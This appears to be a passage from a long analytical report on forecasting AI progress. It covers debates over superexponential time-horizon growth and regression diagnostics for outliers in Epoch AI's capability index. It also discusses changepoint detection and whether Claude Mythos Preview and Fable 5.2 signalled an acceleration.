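The bracket reaches zero at t = T/(1 − q), where the horizon becomes infinite. The forecast started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with T at 4.5 months and q at 0.9, so this happens after 45 months. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of 1.5 months of work, and another thought ten years. Reaching these thresholds would take 45 and 73 months with a constant doubling time, but 29 and 37 months with the shrinking one, before accounting for AI speeding up its own development.

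titotal pointed out that the date of the infinite point depends on neither the starting horizon nor the threshold. A model that starts at one nanosecond would reach a trillion years by the same date. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, since they think the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. The reply answers the nanosecond example, but it leaves the forecast very sensitive to two uncertain numbers. With q at 0.92, the group's later central estimate, one extra month on the current doubling time delays the infinite point by 12.5 months.

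titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's scores, each with three parameters. They were almost indistinguishable within the data, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

Shortening the delay between training and release makes progress look faster than it was. If developers finish two models a year apart and release the first after seven months and the second after one, the releases are only six months apart and progress looks twice as fast. The group had originally cited shorter delays as further evidence of superexponential growth, when they actually weaken the case for it, and it dropped the argument. It also fixed a bug in how the model handled AI's effect on research speed, which moved the median date back nine months. Together, all the corrections from titotal and another critic moved one forecaster's median from August 2027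 to November 2029.

Later scores allow a rough test of the curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the 15-minute horizon at 80% reliability, has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1. The November 2026 figure of 27 hours is 27 times as long. The AI 2027 curve implies 61-fold growth counting from that model's release in February 2025, or 43-fold counting from the scenario's publication in April. A steady doubling time of 4.5 months implies 25-fold or 20-fold growth, respectively. Growth so far has been closer to the steady version, though the comparison assumes that 50% and 80% horizons grew at the same rate, and the change of suite adds uncertainty. This doesn't rule out curvature that begins at longer horizons.

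### The argument from very long tasks

The authors expect superexponential growth mainly for reasons other than the scores. They argue that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because the horizon is measured in human completion times. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. Kwa and colleagues had made the same point in METR's original paper.

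Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, objects that no complex system is perfectly reliable. If an AI succeeded at 99% of million-year tasks, it would succeed only about 90% of the time at a ten-million-year task made up of ten such tasks in a row, and most ten-million-year tasks would be harder than that. Whatever success threshold is chosen, the AI would fall below it at some task length.

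The AI Futures Project answers that a longer task also gives an AI more time to recover from mistakes. A coder working 100 times faster than a human could make 100 attempts in the time allowed. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the coder could recognise a correct result, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often an AI can detect and undo its errors. Even if the horizon does become infinite, this argument doesn't establish how it grows before then. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before that point, though the AI Futures Project thinks that unlikely.

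They also argue that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires planning, dividing up work and correcting errors. Because these skills apply to every long project, they expect later doublings to need less additional progress. titotal doubts this for language models, which have far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones. Hilton thinks that combining ten intricate million-year projects could be a hard problem in itself.

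Eli Lifland, a co-author, tried to estimate the curvature by comparing the difficulty of different steps. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied a q of about 0.93. Comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years implied about 0.7. He thinks the group's formula bends too much at short horizons relative to long ones, and expects substantial curvature to begin between weeks and months. METR's best measured horizon, 27 hours, is still below that range.

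### How little the past scores show

After GPT-5's release, Hilton argued that forecasters should give no more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit to the existing scores. He attributed the recent speed-up to the rapid early growth of reinforcement learning, which could not last. A new technique could cause another burst, but the shape of one burst can't be used to predict when the next will come.

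Hilton also had a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. Doubling a task's length halves how often training produces feedback, so training for the longer task should take about twice as much computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, horizons should too. His alternative was to match the period of data to the length of the forecast, using the last year's trend to forecast one year ahead and the last five years' trend to forecast five. That approach would have done well for November 2026, since Kwa and colleagues' fit to recent models, extended from o3, came close to the measured horizon.

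Lifland mostly agreed about the data. He said the superexponential option rested on the conceptual arguments, and that the scores barely distinguished the two kinds of growth.

Later in 2026, Hilton found a possible counterexample in mathematics. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had described the length of problems AI could solve as growing roughly tenfold a year, from five-second school exercises to Olympiad problems that take people about 100 minutes. At that rate, AI would next have solved problems that take 15 hours. Instead, it solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous open questions, at least a year before Brown expected. Mathematicians can spend thousands of hours on a single problem, so this looks like a jump more than a hundredfold beyond the trend.

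Hilton says that strong support for such a jump would be substantial evidence against his view. But famous solutions are a selected sample, and a time horizon requires a fixed success rate across many comparable problems. One respondent estimated that AI solves only about 20% of problems at that level. It is also hard to decide how long a problem "takes" when most mathematicians could never solve it.

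### How many years the curvature is worth

The AI Futures Project replaced its forecast in December 2025 with the *AI Futures Model*. The new model kept superexponential growth but put full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because the project expected less help from AI before that point. The model's first major milestone is an "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff.

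In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that changing the curvature parameter alone could move this milestone from 2028 to 2049. The formula above gives a difference of only 18 months. Starting from 27 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months, reaching a horizon of 125 working years takes 48 months with q at 1 and 30 months with q at 0.92. Much of the extra delay in the full model probably comes from its assumption that computing power and staff will grow more slowly in later years, which makes any doublings still needed by then take longer.

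Curvature also magnifies the effect of ordinary changes in the data on the forecast. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of METR's new task suite. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the simple formula with q at 0.92, the same cut brings the infinite point forward by 19 months.

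Kwa's alternative leaves out time horizons and superexponential capability growth. It has 8 parameters instead of 33, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research is mid-2032. Removing superexponential growth therefore doesn't by itself push the forecast to mid-century, although the milestone is different and the result depends on Kwa's estimates of how quickly better models automate research.

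By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had also come to prefer measuring coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI, because people's views on curvature led to such different forecasts. Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a threshold of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. Growing from 1 to 19 would take only 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling were 8% shorter than the one before, that would shorten the total by less than three months.

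The starting value is much less certain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 but probably underestimated it, since people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4. At the same growth rate, reaching the same level would take 33 months from 1.2 and 13 months from 4.

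## One model far from the trend

Epoch AI's separate ECI trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models show how much one score can matter. In the September 2026 data, the 13 reasoning records, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rise by 14.2 points a year. The ten non-reasoning records, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rise by 6.4 points a year, so progress with reasoning models looks 2.2 times as fast.

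Much of that difference depends on GPT-4. Without it, the non-reasoning records rise by 10.8 points a year, and the speed-up is only 1.3 times. No reasoning model matters nearly as much. Dropping any one of them leaves that slope between 13.8 and 14.6. (These slopes, and the statistics for GPT-4 below, are calculations from Epoch AI's table of scores.)

### How far one point moves the line

A point's leverage in a straight-line fit has an exact value:

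hᵢ = 1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)² / Σ(tⱼ − t̄)²

The leverage of a record at date tᵢ is how far the fitted line moves at that date when the record's score rises by one point. It depends only on the dates. The leverages in a straight-line fit always add up to two, so the average for ten records is 0.2. GPT-4 came out 483 days before the average date of the non-reasoning records, while every other record is within 233 days of that average. GPT-4's leverage is therefore 0.68. If it had scored ten points lower, the line at its date would be 6.8 points lower. The next highest leverage in the series is 0.24, for GPT-4.5.

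A point with high leverage pulls the line towards itself, which makes its residual look harmless. GPT-4 scored 126.2 and the line gives 123.0 for its date. The residual of 3.2 points is only 1.6 times the typical scatter s, which is 2.0. A studentised residual corrects for this pull:

rᵢ = eᵢ / (s√(1 − hᵢ))

For GPT-4, r is 2.8, which is still too low because GPT-4 also inflates s. The externally studentised residual uses the s from a fit that leaves out the point being tested. Leaving out GPT-4 lowers s from 2.0 points to 0.46 and raises GPT-4's residual to 12.3. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest of ten such residuals would exceed 4 only about 5% of the time.

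The figure of 12.3 overstates how unusual GPT-4 is. The other nine models lie within 0.9 points of the line fitted to them, much closer than their published error ranges suggest, probably because ECI scores share many of their errors. GPT-4's 90% range, 120.8 to 130.1, implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The line through the later models, extended back to March 2023, gives 116.3. GPT-4 is 9.9 points above that, or about 3.5 of those standard deviations, before allowing for any error in the line.

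Leverage measures how much a point could move the fit, and the studentised residual measures how badly the point disagrees with the rest. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined them into one measure of influence. For a straight line, Cook's distance is

Dᵢ = (rᵢ² / 2) × hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

Analysts usually investigate any point with a distance above 1. GPT-4's distance is 8.1. No other non-reasoning model exceeds 0.21, and the highest among the reasoning models is o1's, at 0.39.

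The most direct check is to leave out each point in turn and refit. For the slope, a formula gives the answer without a new fit:

slope without point i = b − (tᵢ − t̄)eᵢ / [(1 − hᵢ)Σ(tⱼ − t̄)²]

For GPT-4, this raises the slope from 6.4 to 10.8, and the non-reasoning line reaches 150 points in May 2026 instead of June 2027. GPT-5, a reasoning model, reached that score in August 2025. Cook and Weisberg warn in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* that a fitted model may reflect the peculiarities of a few cases more than the overall relationship.

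### Fits that resist outliers

A robust fit limits the influence of unusual points without deleting any. Huber's method gives full weight to every point whose residual e is smaller in size than ks, and a weight of ks/|e| to the rest. The usual k is 1.345, and s comes from the median absolute residual, which one extreme value barely affects. The forecaster fits the line, calculates the weights, refits with them and repeats until the line stops changing. GPT-4 gets a final weight of 0.29, and the slope is 8.3.

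The Theil–Sen method calculates the slope between every pair of points and takes the median. The ten non-reasoning models form 45 pairs. All nine pairs that include GPT-4 have slopes below 6 points a year, but the median of all 45 slopes is 10.9. Without GPT-4, the median would be 11.1.

The two methods differ in their breakdown point, which is the share of the data that can be arbitrarily wrong before the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong too. For least squares it is effectively zero, because one bad point can ruin the estimate. Huber's is also zero if the bad point can lie at an extreme date. Its weights depend only on residuals, and a point with enough leverage pulls the fitted line close to it, so its residual stays small. This is why Huber's method moved the estimate only part of the way from 6.4 to 10.8.

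Theil–Sen has a breakdown point of 29%. If a share ε of the points is bad, about (1 − ε)² of the pairs contain only good points, and the bad points can't move the median slope arbitrarily far while those pairs are the majority. With ten models, two bad ones affect 17 of the 45 pairs, but three affect 24, which is more than half. The repeated median, a variant of Theil–Sen, finds the median slope between each point and all the others, then takes the median of those medians. It tolerates bad data in almost half the points and gives 11.1 here.

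| Fit to the non-reasoning records | Points a year | Reasoning speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, all ten | 6.4 | 2.2× |
| Huber, all ten | 8.3 | 1.7× |
| Least squares without GPT-4, series rebuilt | 9.5 | 1.5× |
| Least squares without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 1.3× |
| Theil–Sen, all ten | 10.9 | 1.3× |

The table includes a third row because deleting a record-setter changes which other models count as records. Without GPT-4's March 2023 version, its June version (121.9 points) and an early GPT-4 Turbo (126.0) would join the series. Starting the series at the June version gives a slope of 9.5 points a year. Adding PaLM 2-L, a weaker Google model from May 2023, would bring the slope back to 10.9.

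### Outliers that hide each other

Leave-one-out tests can fail when there are two unusual points, because each keeps the line close to the other. Statisticians call this masking. The December 2025 version of the ECI, which Epoch AI extended to older models, shows how complete it can be. In that version GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022, about 13 points above the line through the later non-reasoning models. Adding it to the ten records gives these slopes:

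| Models left out | Points a year |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 6.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.4 |
| Both | 10.8 |

With GPT-3.5 in the data, GPT-4's externally studentised residual drops from 12.3 to 1.5 and its Cook's distance from 8.1 to 0.3. GPT-3.5 doesn't stand out either, so a forecaster who tested one model at a time would find nothing wrong, although the two together nearly halve the slope. The Theil–Sen slope is 9.9. It is less affected because two outliers among eleven points are below the estimator's breakdown point.

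An outlier can also make a normal point look unusual. Claude 3 Opus is 2.7 points below the line fitted to all ten records, but 0.1 below when the fit leaves out GPT-4.

We cannot tell from the data whether the two early models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are outliers or evidence that growth was slow before 2024. Slow growth would make them agree with each other in exactly this way.

### Temporary and lasting effects

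Regression diagnostics ignore the order of the points, but in a time series, what happens after an unusual point also matters. The statistician A. J. Fox distinguished two cases in 1972, according to *Outliers in Time Series* (Burman and Otto, 1988). An additive outlier affects a single observation, while an innovational outlier is a shock to the process that generates the series, so it affects all later observations as well.

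Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, worked with four types. Each begins with an effect of size ω:

| Type | At the event | One step later | Two steps later | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | ω | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporary change | ω | 0.7ω | 0.49ω | 0 |
| Level shift | ω | ω | ω | ω |
| Innovational outlier | ω | depends on the series | depends on the series | 0 or lasting |

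They recommend a factor of 0.7. An innovational outlier carries through to later values as any other shock to the series would. Its effect fades if the series tends to return to its trend, and lasts if the series is a random walk.

Their procedure first fits a model to the series, then divides the size of each possible effect by its standard error, for every date and type of effect. If the largest value passes a threshold, the analyst removes that effect and searches again. This one-at-a-time search is vulnerable to masking, so the next stage estimates all the suspected effects together and drops any that no longer pass. The analyst then refits the model to the adjusted series and repeats the search with the cleaner estimates.

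Chen and Liu's analysis of monthly sales at American variety stores from 1967 to 1979 shows why the type of outlier matters. When they allowed only additive and innovational outliers, their procedure found six, including three in consecutive months of 1976. When they allowed all four types, it found three, and a single level shift of about −16% replaced the run in 1976. Burman and Otto attribute the drop to the closure of the W. T. Grant chain. An analyst who deleted the three months as outliers would have kept forecasting sales at the old level, which included the closed stores.

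Capability series are too short for this procedure to work well. In simulated series of 100 observations, Chen and Liu's method correctly identified only about 50% to 60% of outliers that were three standard deviations in size, though it found most outliers of four or five standard deviations. They studied the thresholds using series of at least 50 observations. They also found that additive outliers and temporary changes distorted ordinary estimates more when they occurred near either end of a series than in the middle.

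GPT-4 is especially hard to classify because it is the first point in the series. Treating it as an additive outlier of +9.9 gives exactly the same fit as a downward shift of 9.9 immediately afterwards. The newest point is ambiguous for the same reason. A model far ahead of its time also keeps later models out of the frontier series until they catch up, so an upward outlier appears as a jump followed by a gap, which is also how a real slowdown looks.

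### GPT-4 as an exception

On one reading, the underlying trend was steady at about 11 points a year, and OpenAI reached GPT-4's level early. The nearly straight line through the nine later records supports this, as do the scores of OpenAI's competitors, which had no slow year after March 2023. Outside OpenAI, the best score in Epoch AI's table was 109.7 for Meta's LLaMA-65B in February 2023. It then rose to 119.5 for Claude 2 in July 2023, 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and 135.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. A line through all the non-reasoning records from outside OpenAI rises by 12.6 points a year, or 10.6 if it starts with Claude 2.

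GPT-4 may be far from the trend because OpenAI made one very large investment in training before anyone else did. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and scored 3.8 points more, but Epoch AI estimates that it took only about 30% more operations to train.

However, the steady rise of competitors doesn't show that the frontier itself would have risen at that pace. Companies catching up can copy published methods, hire people who know what worked and aim for a level they know is possible.

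### GPT-4 as the true frontier

On the other reading, the frontier was at 126 in March 2023 and barely moved for a year. In that case, anyone forecasting the abilities of the best available model should keep both the high score and the slow year in the data.

METR's tasks provide a second measurement. On its first suite, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023. GPT-4 Turbo reached 6.6 minutes in April 2024, and the best model in between reached 8.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reached 18.7 minutes in June 2024. GPT-4's high ECI score is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the index. Measurement error in that score is also not enough to explain the low ten-point slope, which would rise only to 8.8 if GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of its 90% range.

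The steady line also puts the frontier at 116.3 when GPT-4 came out, below the 118.6 that GPT-3.5 had scored a year earlier. GPT-3.5's error range is wide, from 104 to 122, but a forecaster has to treat both models as exceptional to keep the line straight.

Robust fits are biased against this reading. They follow the majority of points, and a frontier series has few points from slow periods because few models set records then. GPT-4 is the only record in the first 352 days of a 716-day series. Theil–Sen therefore has one observation from those 352 days and nine from the last year, so its slope of 10.9 is essentially the slope of the last year. Carrying each record forward day by day, which weights the slow period by its full length, lowers the least-squares slope to 5.2.

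The second reading better describes what people could use, and GPT-4 belongs in the frontier series. But a single line rising 6.4 points a year fits neither the flat year nor the year after it. Epoch AI's December 2025 hinge fit also put the change in spring 2024, before any reasoning model was public.

The pace just before reasoning models is the fairer baseline for estimating what they changed. Against that baseline, the slope rises from 10.8 to 14.2 points per year, a difference of about 4.5 standard errors if the errors are independent. The reasoning line is also 4.9 points above the non-reasoning line on the day o1-mini came out, or more than five months of progress at the earlier pace. The change looks like a level shift with a modest slope change, whereas the fit to all ten records suggested mainly a slope change.

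Extending the reasoning trend gives the same dates either way, because GPT-4 is not in that fit. GPT-4 matters to a forecaster who expects another speed-up like the last one. At 14.2 points a year, a gain of 15 points takes nearly 13 months. It would take less than 10 months after another 1.3-fold speed-up and less than 6 after another 2.2-fold one. Someone who expects slow spells to recur could instead use the average pace from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, 11.2 points a year, at which the same gain would take 16 months.

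### What a forecaster may delete

An outlier is easy to handle when it comes from a data error, such as the apparent dating error for Gemini 1.5 Pro in Epoch AI's December data. The forecaster should correct the error if possible and delete the data point if not. The forecaster also has to check models near the trend line, because people look for mistakes mostly in results that surprise them, so errors that happen to fit the trend go unnoticed.

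Contamination means a model saw test questions or answers in training, so its score partly measures memory. The forecaster should remove the affected tests and rescore all the models without them, rather than drop the model with the suspicious result. METR did something similar when it recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without publicly available tasks.

A forecast of what companies can build should include unreleased models, since their results are genuine, but a forecast of what the public can use should exclude them. The difficulty is applying the same rule to every year. In Epoch AI's December data, three of the four records from before 2023 belong to Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, which Epoch lists as unreleased. A series that includes such models in its early years but only public ones later underestimates progress in what companies can build.

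An unusually expensive model's score is still valid. A forecaster interested in affordable AI can set a cost limit but has to apply it to every model. Five of the 13 reasoning records belong to OpenAI's "pro" versions, which use more computing power per answer. Leaving out all five and rebuilding the series lowers the slope from 14.2 to 13.2 points a year. Removing only the one furthest above the trend line would be selecting data based on the result. Researchers who study training compute have had the same argument over AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

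A correct score should stay in the data, however far it is from the trend. The forecaster can give it less weight in a robust fit or show the forecast with and without it. Burman and Otto recommend looking for an external cause first. In American construction data, they traced 37 of the 44 outliers that their method found consistently to extreme weather. For an AI model, the cause might be a faulty test, which would justify correcting the score, or a one-time jump in spending, which would explain the score but leave it valid.

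Burman and Otto tested whether adjusting outliers improves forecasts. They held back the last three years of 45 monthly economic series with outliers and forecast them in three-month steps. Adjusting the outliers left the average error the same or smaller in 30 of the series and made it larger in 15, by more than 1% in eight of those. Neither the number of outliers nor the improvement in fit predicted which series would benefit. They suggest testing each series on held-back data. This is practical with hundreds of monthly figures but hardly possible with ten record-setting models.

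## Judging whether the trend has just changed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174 on the ECI, five points more than the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's September trend for reasoning models gives 167.9 for that date. The new score could be an outlier, a level shift or the first sign of faster growth, and each reading leads to a different forecast:

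| Reading of Fable 5.2 | Trend on 9 Feb 2027 | Trend on 9 May 2027 | Reaches 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 171.5 | 174.9 | May 2028 |
| Level shift | 177.6 | 181.0 | December 2027 |
| Faster growth since June 2026 | 181.2 | 188.3 | May 2027 |

The last row assumes that growth sped up when Claude Fable 5 came out in June and has since averaged 28.8 points a year, the rate needed to reach 174. On the day of the release, all three interpretations fit the data equally well.

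Reasoning models typically scatter about 1.2 points around their trend, so one or two more record-setting models should show whether the trend has changed or Fable 5.2 is an outlier. But if it is an outlier, the trend won't catch up with it until mid-April 2027, and there may be no new record before then. A forecaster who looks only at record-setting models would have to treat the lack of a new record as evidence. Strong models that narrowly miss the record provide evidence sooner.

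### How unusual the score was

Adding only Fable 5.2 to the 13 reasoning records in Epoch AI's September table steepens the trend from 14.2 to 15.6 points a year. The new trend line reaches 190 in February 2028, a date that matches none of the three readings.

GPT-6 Astra also belongs in the series. Its score of 169 is 1.5 to 3.8 points above the September trend for any release date in September or October, and including it gives a slope of 15.5 to 15.9.

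The scores also come from two versions of the index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a switch to a Bayesian method on 4 November, five days before Fable 5.2 came out. One reason for the switch was to get better-justified uncertainty estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Bogaart and colleagues report that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average. A one-point error in Fable 5.2's score would put the slope at 15.4 or 15.8, depending on its direction.

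The strongest models may have moved by more than the average. The title of a post by Tim H (2026), *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, suggests one possible reason. An S-curve never quite reaches 100%, so a perfect score must be clipped to a slightly lower value before the curve can be fitted. The choice of value matters because 99.9% is one and a half times as high as 99% in log-odds. It could affect the best models most, since they have the most perfect scores.

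How surprising a score of 174 is depends on which errors the forecaster includes. The ordinary formula includes only the scatter of the 13 models around the trend line and the uncertainty in the line. It gives a standard error of 1.4 points for a new model on that date, so the score of Fable 5.2 is 4.3 standard errors above the trend. Under this formula, a score that high would occur less than once in a thousand times. Epoch AI also allows for errors in the scores by refitting the trend in 500 bootstrap versions of the index. Its 90% prediction interval runs from 164.4 to 173.9, so the chance of a score this high is about one in twenty.

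A single record above the forecast interval is weak evidence that the trend has changed when forecasters check every new record. If the trend never changed and each record had an independent 5% chance of landing above the interval, the chance of at least one false alarm in 13 records would be 49%.

### Monitoring as scores arrive

The break tests for a completed series assume that the forecaster runs them once. In *Monitoring Structural Change* (1996), the economists Chia-Shang James Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White pointed out that anyone who repeats such a test after every new observation will eventually find a break in a stable series. They proposed tests whose limits rise over time, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm fixed however long the monitoring lasts. One of these tests uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

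1. Fit the trend to m past observations that the forecaster is willing to treat as stable.
2. Forecast each new score from all the earlier data and divide the forecast error by its standard error. For a straight line, that standard error is s√(1 + h), where s is the scatter in the stable period and h is the leverage formula evaluated at the new date.
3. Add up these standardised errors.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum passes the limit.

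For speed-ups only, and a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the limit after n observations in total is approximately

√(n(4.6 + ln(n/m)))

With the 13 reasoning records as the stable period, the limit for the next model is 8.1, and Fable 5.2 alone contributes 4.3. The test accumulates evidence over several models, so a single model released that day would have had to score about 179 to trigger the alarm.

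If GPT-6 Astra came out at the start of October, it and Fable 5.2 bring the sum to 5.8, below the limit of 8.4. By 17 November, Epoch AI ranked Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index. A third point near 174 would bring the sum to about 8.6, just below a limit of 8.8. The limits assume a long stable period and independent errors. Thirteen models that share the same benchmarks don't meet either assumption well, so the true false-alarm rate is probably above 5%.

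Setting the limit high enough to make false alarms rare also delays the detection of real changes. Suppose growth had doubled from 14.2 to 28.4 points a year in June 2026, with a new record every 53 days as before and no noise in the new scores. The alarm would come at the fourth record, seven months after the change. With a lower limit that allows false alarms roughly 40% of the time, it would come at the second record, after three and a half months.

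Ryan Adams and David MacKay proposed a different approach in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007). It gives a probability for every possible age of the current trend instead of a yes-or-no alarm. In a version that lets a new trend begin with the newest score, the steps are:

1. Choose H, the prior chance that a break occurs at any one observation.
2. For each possible starting point of the current trend, forecast the new score from the data since then, and calculate how probable the actual score was.
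3. Multiply the existing probability of that starting point by this figure and by 1 − H.
4. For a break at the new score, multiply H by the probability of the score under a broad guess about where a new trend might begin.
5. Rescale the results so that they add up to one, and repeat when the next score arrives.

A Bayesian calculation can compare a break at Fable 5.2 with no break, assuming one break per 30 records (about one every four years at the recent pace) and breaks that typically move the next score by five points. The probability of a break is 65% if the only noise is the scatter of the 13 models, but 5% if the noise is as wide as the upper half of Epoch AI's interval. Measurement error accounts for almost all of this difference, so Bayesian updating doesn't remove the dependence on it.

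This simple version also has no category for outliers, so it treats a single strange score as a break until later models' scores return to the old trend. A forecaster can add outliers as another possibility, but must then guess how common they are.

### A simulated acceleration

Ho and colleagues used simulations to estimate how soon their method, which underlies the ECI, could detect a speed-up. They simulated models whose true ability grew by about 0.55 units a year (one unit is about 24 ECI points) and then accelerated at a known date, such as the start of 2027. The difficulty of the simulated benchmarks rose steadily throughout.

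One example configuration had 30 benchmarks and 600 models released over ten years. Each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discarded scores too close to 0% or 100%. They estimated every model's ability from the remaining scores, then fitted a line with one break to the frontier without specifying the break date in advance. They declared an acceleration if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a chosen factor.

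When all models accelerated and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Other conditions changed the delay:

- Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.
- Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.
- Accelerations of four or eight times were hardly any quicker to detect than a doubling.

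In simulated data with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If a forecaster initially gives a real doubling a 10% chance, and the method never misses one, an alarm raises that probability to only 23% at the average false-positive rate. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations, and suggest that methods designed for sequential testing might do better.

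A break is probably harder to detect in real data than in the simulation. The example noise of 0.05 units equals 1.2 ECI points, about the scatter of the 13 reasoning records. But the simulated errors are independent, while real models share benchmarks and training methods, which may correlate their errors. The paper's formula also includes random noise only before the break. If the simulation followed it literally, the accelerated models were unrealistically easy to recognise.

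The method's threshold for a break was a twofold change in pace. It would not have flagged the real break of April 2024, when the pace rose by a factor of 1.95, even with more than a year of later data.

### Eight months of progress in two

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The company keeps its own version of the ECI, with internal benchmarks as well as public ones. To check for an acceleration, it chose a break point, estimated the slope on each side and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the results:

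| Break placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

A short calculation explains why the ratio is so sensitive to the break point. If a new model is δ points above the old trend, and a second line bends upwards at date c to meet it at date T, then

ratio = 1 + δ / (b(T − c))

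where b is the old slope. The closer the break is to the newest model, the larger the ratio, without limit. For Fable 5.2, 6.1 points above a trend of 14.2 a year, the ratio is 1.4 with a break a year earlier, 2.0 with a break at Fable 5 and 3.6 with a break two months before release. Someone who sees a surprising model and places the break just before it will always find a dramatic acceleration.

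The article's headline comes from the higher ratio, since two months at 4.28 times the old pace equals 8.6 months of earlier progress. Reading the scores off Anthropic's graph gave a smaller gain, from about 153 to about 161, or six months of progress. The author suggested that the reading might be off. The difference could also arise because the fitted line was below Opus 4.6's own score, so the steeper segment started from a lower point.

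Forecasting AI Futures also calculated that if the time horizon began doubling every month, it would reach 11,136 hours, more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. The author thought this was unlikely and that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. The time horizon measured in November was 27 hours.

Outside analysts disputed whether there was a jump. Epoch AI had no official score for Mythos Preview that spring, but Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that converting Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale gave about 161. The September trend gives 159.5 for 7 April, so the model was only about five weeks ahead of it. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7.

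The converted score may even be slightly too high. Todd explains that Anthropic set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, while Epoch AI sets the June version to 130, and that the conversion didn't fully correct for this. The October version scores 134.3 on Epoch AI's scale. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the mistake would stretch the scale by 27% and exaggerate every score above 150. It would exaggerate the slopes before and after a break by the same factor, so their ratio wouldn't change.

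A reader of Todd's article pointed out that both sides used the same Anthropic data. One side compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's earlier models, and the other compared it with the whole industry. Anthropic had been behind, so a large jump could bring it level with the frontier without moving the frontier much. In Epoch AI's table, Opus 4.5 was 4.3 points below the reasoning trend and Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below.

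Todd thought the most plausible explanation was a fluke or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that the model was about five times as large. A company can't repeat such an increase every two months. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

The available estimates of the productivity uplift from AI were also too small to account for the higher ratio. In an informal poll of 130 people, Anthropic's staff put their uplift from Mythos Preview at about fourfold, and the company thought it would take an uplift about ten times as large to double the overall rate of progress. If the rate of progress grows as a power of productivity, Anthropic's figures imply a power of about 0.19, so a fourfold uplift would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that a fourfold uplift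 would make progress 1.75 times as fast, which implies a power of 0.40. But Greenblatt put the true uplift at only 1.6-fold, which at that power would make progress 1.2 times as fast.

Later models didn't support the 4.28-fold estimate. Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, was back on Anthropic's old trend. Fable 5, a public model from the same line as Mythos, was half a point above Epoch AI's trend in June. The milder estimate, which put the break at Opus 4.5, held up much better.

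### METR's estimate for Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews with staff and a review of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models.

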